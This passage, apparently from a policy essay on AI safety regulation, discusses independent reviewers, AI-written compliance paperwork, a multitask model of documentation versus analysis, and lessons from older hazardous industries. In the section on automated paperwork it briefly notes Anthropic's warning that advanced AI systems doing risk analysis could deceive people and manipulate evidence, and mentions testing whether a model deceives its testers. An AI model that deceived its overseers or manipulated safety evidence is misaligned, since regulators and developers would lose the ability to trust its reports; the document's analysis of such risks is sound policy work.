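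Independent experts are hard to find. Anthropic bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and it does not want reviewers who depend entirely on AI companies for their income. Karnofsky notes that many employees share social circles with potential reviewers and could become major donors to the nonprofits that employ those reviewers.

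### When AI does the paperwork

AI can now write much of a compliance file. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by employees or models. Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring between audits, because a finding can go out of date within days. They also suggest AI could summarize information too sensitive for a company to share directly.

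The multitask model shows how automation could help or harm. The engineer in the earlier example has b at 10, and strict documentation rules set a at 14. If AI takes over all the documentation, the engineer's analysis no longer depends on it and settles at 10.

| Relation between documentation and analysis | Analysis when the engineer writes the documents | Analysis when AI writes them |
| --- | --- | --- |
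| Substitutes (k = 0.5) | 4 | 10 |
| Independent (k = 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Complements (k = −0.5) | 22.7 | 10 |

Automating safety paperwork gives specialists more time for analysis, but it also removes the thinking they would do while writing some of the documents. Anthropic's staff learned about their weaknesses by gathering the evidence for the ASL-3 report themselves, and might have learned less from reading a finished draft. A company could avoid some of this loss by letting AI fill in routine records while people write the central argument.

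AI may also lead companies to produce more safety documents. The Norwegian shipowners' manuals grew because a new procedure was the easiest way to close an audit finding, and AI makes writing one even easier. Regulators could use AI to read the extra pages, but then one AI could write a document and another read it without anyone at the company or the agency thinking about the risk.

Using AI to check safety has another weakness when AI is also the source of the danger. Anthropic warns that advanced systems may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while also being able to deceive people and manipulate evidence. A scaffolding company does not face this risk with its inspection forms.

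### How far older industries are a guide

Frontier AI differs from mining or aviation in several ways, and most of the differences give reasons both for and against prescriptive rules. The most obvious difference is that no instrument measures how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If a rule prescribes a particular test, that test could soon be measuring the wrong thing, but a broad standard leaves an uncertain judgment to a company that wants a particular answer. Precise rules remain practical for simpler facts, such as whether the company tested the version it released or who can copy the weights.

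Any fixed test is risky when AI changes rapidly, as Anthropic found within a year. Companies also miss out on the slow feedback that helped airlines improve their procedures. An airline can study thousands of similar landings, but an AI developer may replace a model before it has finished studying its risks.

There are also very few frontier developers, so a regulator could get to know each of them well, and outsiders can compare their risk reports. But researchers cannot compare hundreds of inspected firms with hundreds of others, as they did in California, so evidence on which rules work will probably stay weak.

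Paperwork is more likely to crowd out safety work at AI companies than in most older industries because specialists are scarce. A construction firm can hire someone else to fill in forms, but a report on whether a model could deceive its testers needs input from the same few people who might otherwise be improving the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of giving the two tasks to different people would work for incident deadlines and routine records, but much less well for the central risk assessment.

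AI companies seem to face much the same commercial pressure as companies in other hazardous industries. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the company's rewrite of its safety rules by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". BP's managers worried about the daily cost of a rig, and Boeing's about losing sales to Airbus. Nothing about AI suggests that its developers will find such pressure easier to resist, although many of their employees joined because they were worried about the risks.

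Those employees may also make Anthropic a poor guide to other developers. In the multitask model, documentation rules can do the most harm at conscientious firms. Karnofsky describes a company where many people wanted to reduce risk anyway, so he was well placed to see what rigid commitments displaced. He thinks a company with little interest in safety would have ignored such commitments until they became inconvenient and then dropped them, an option that exists only while the commitments are voluntary.
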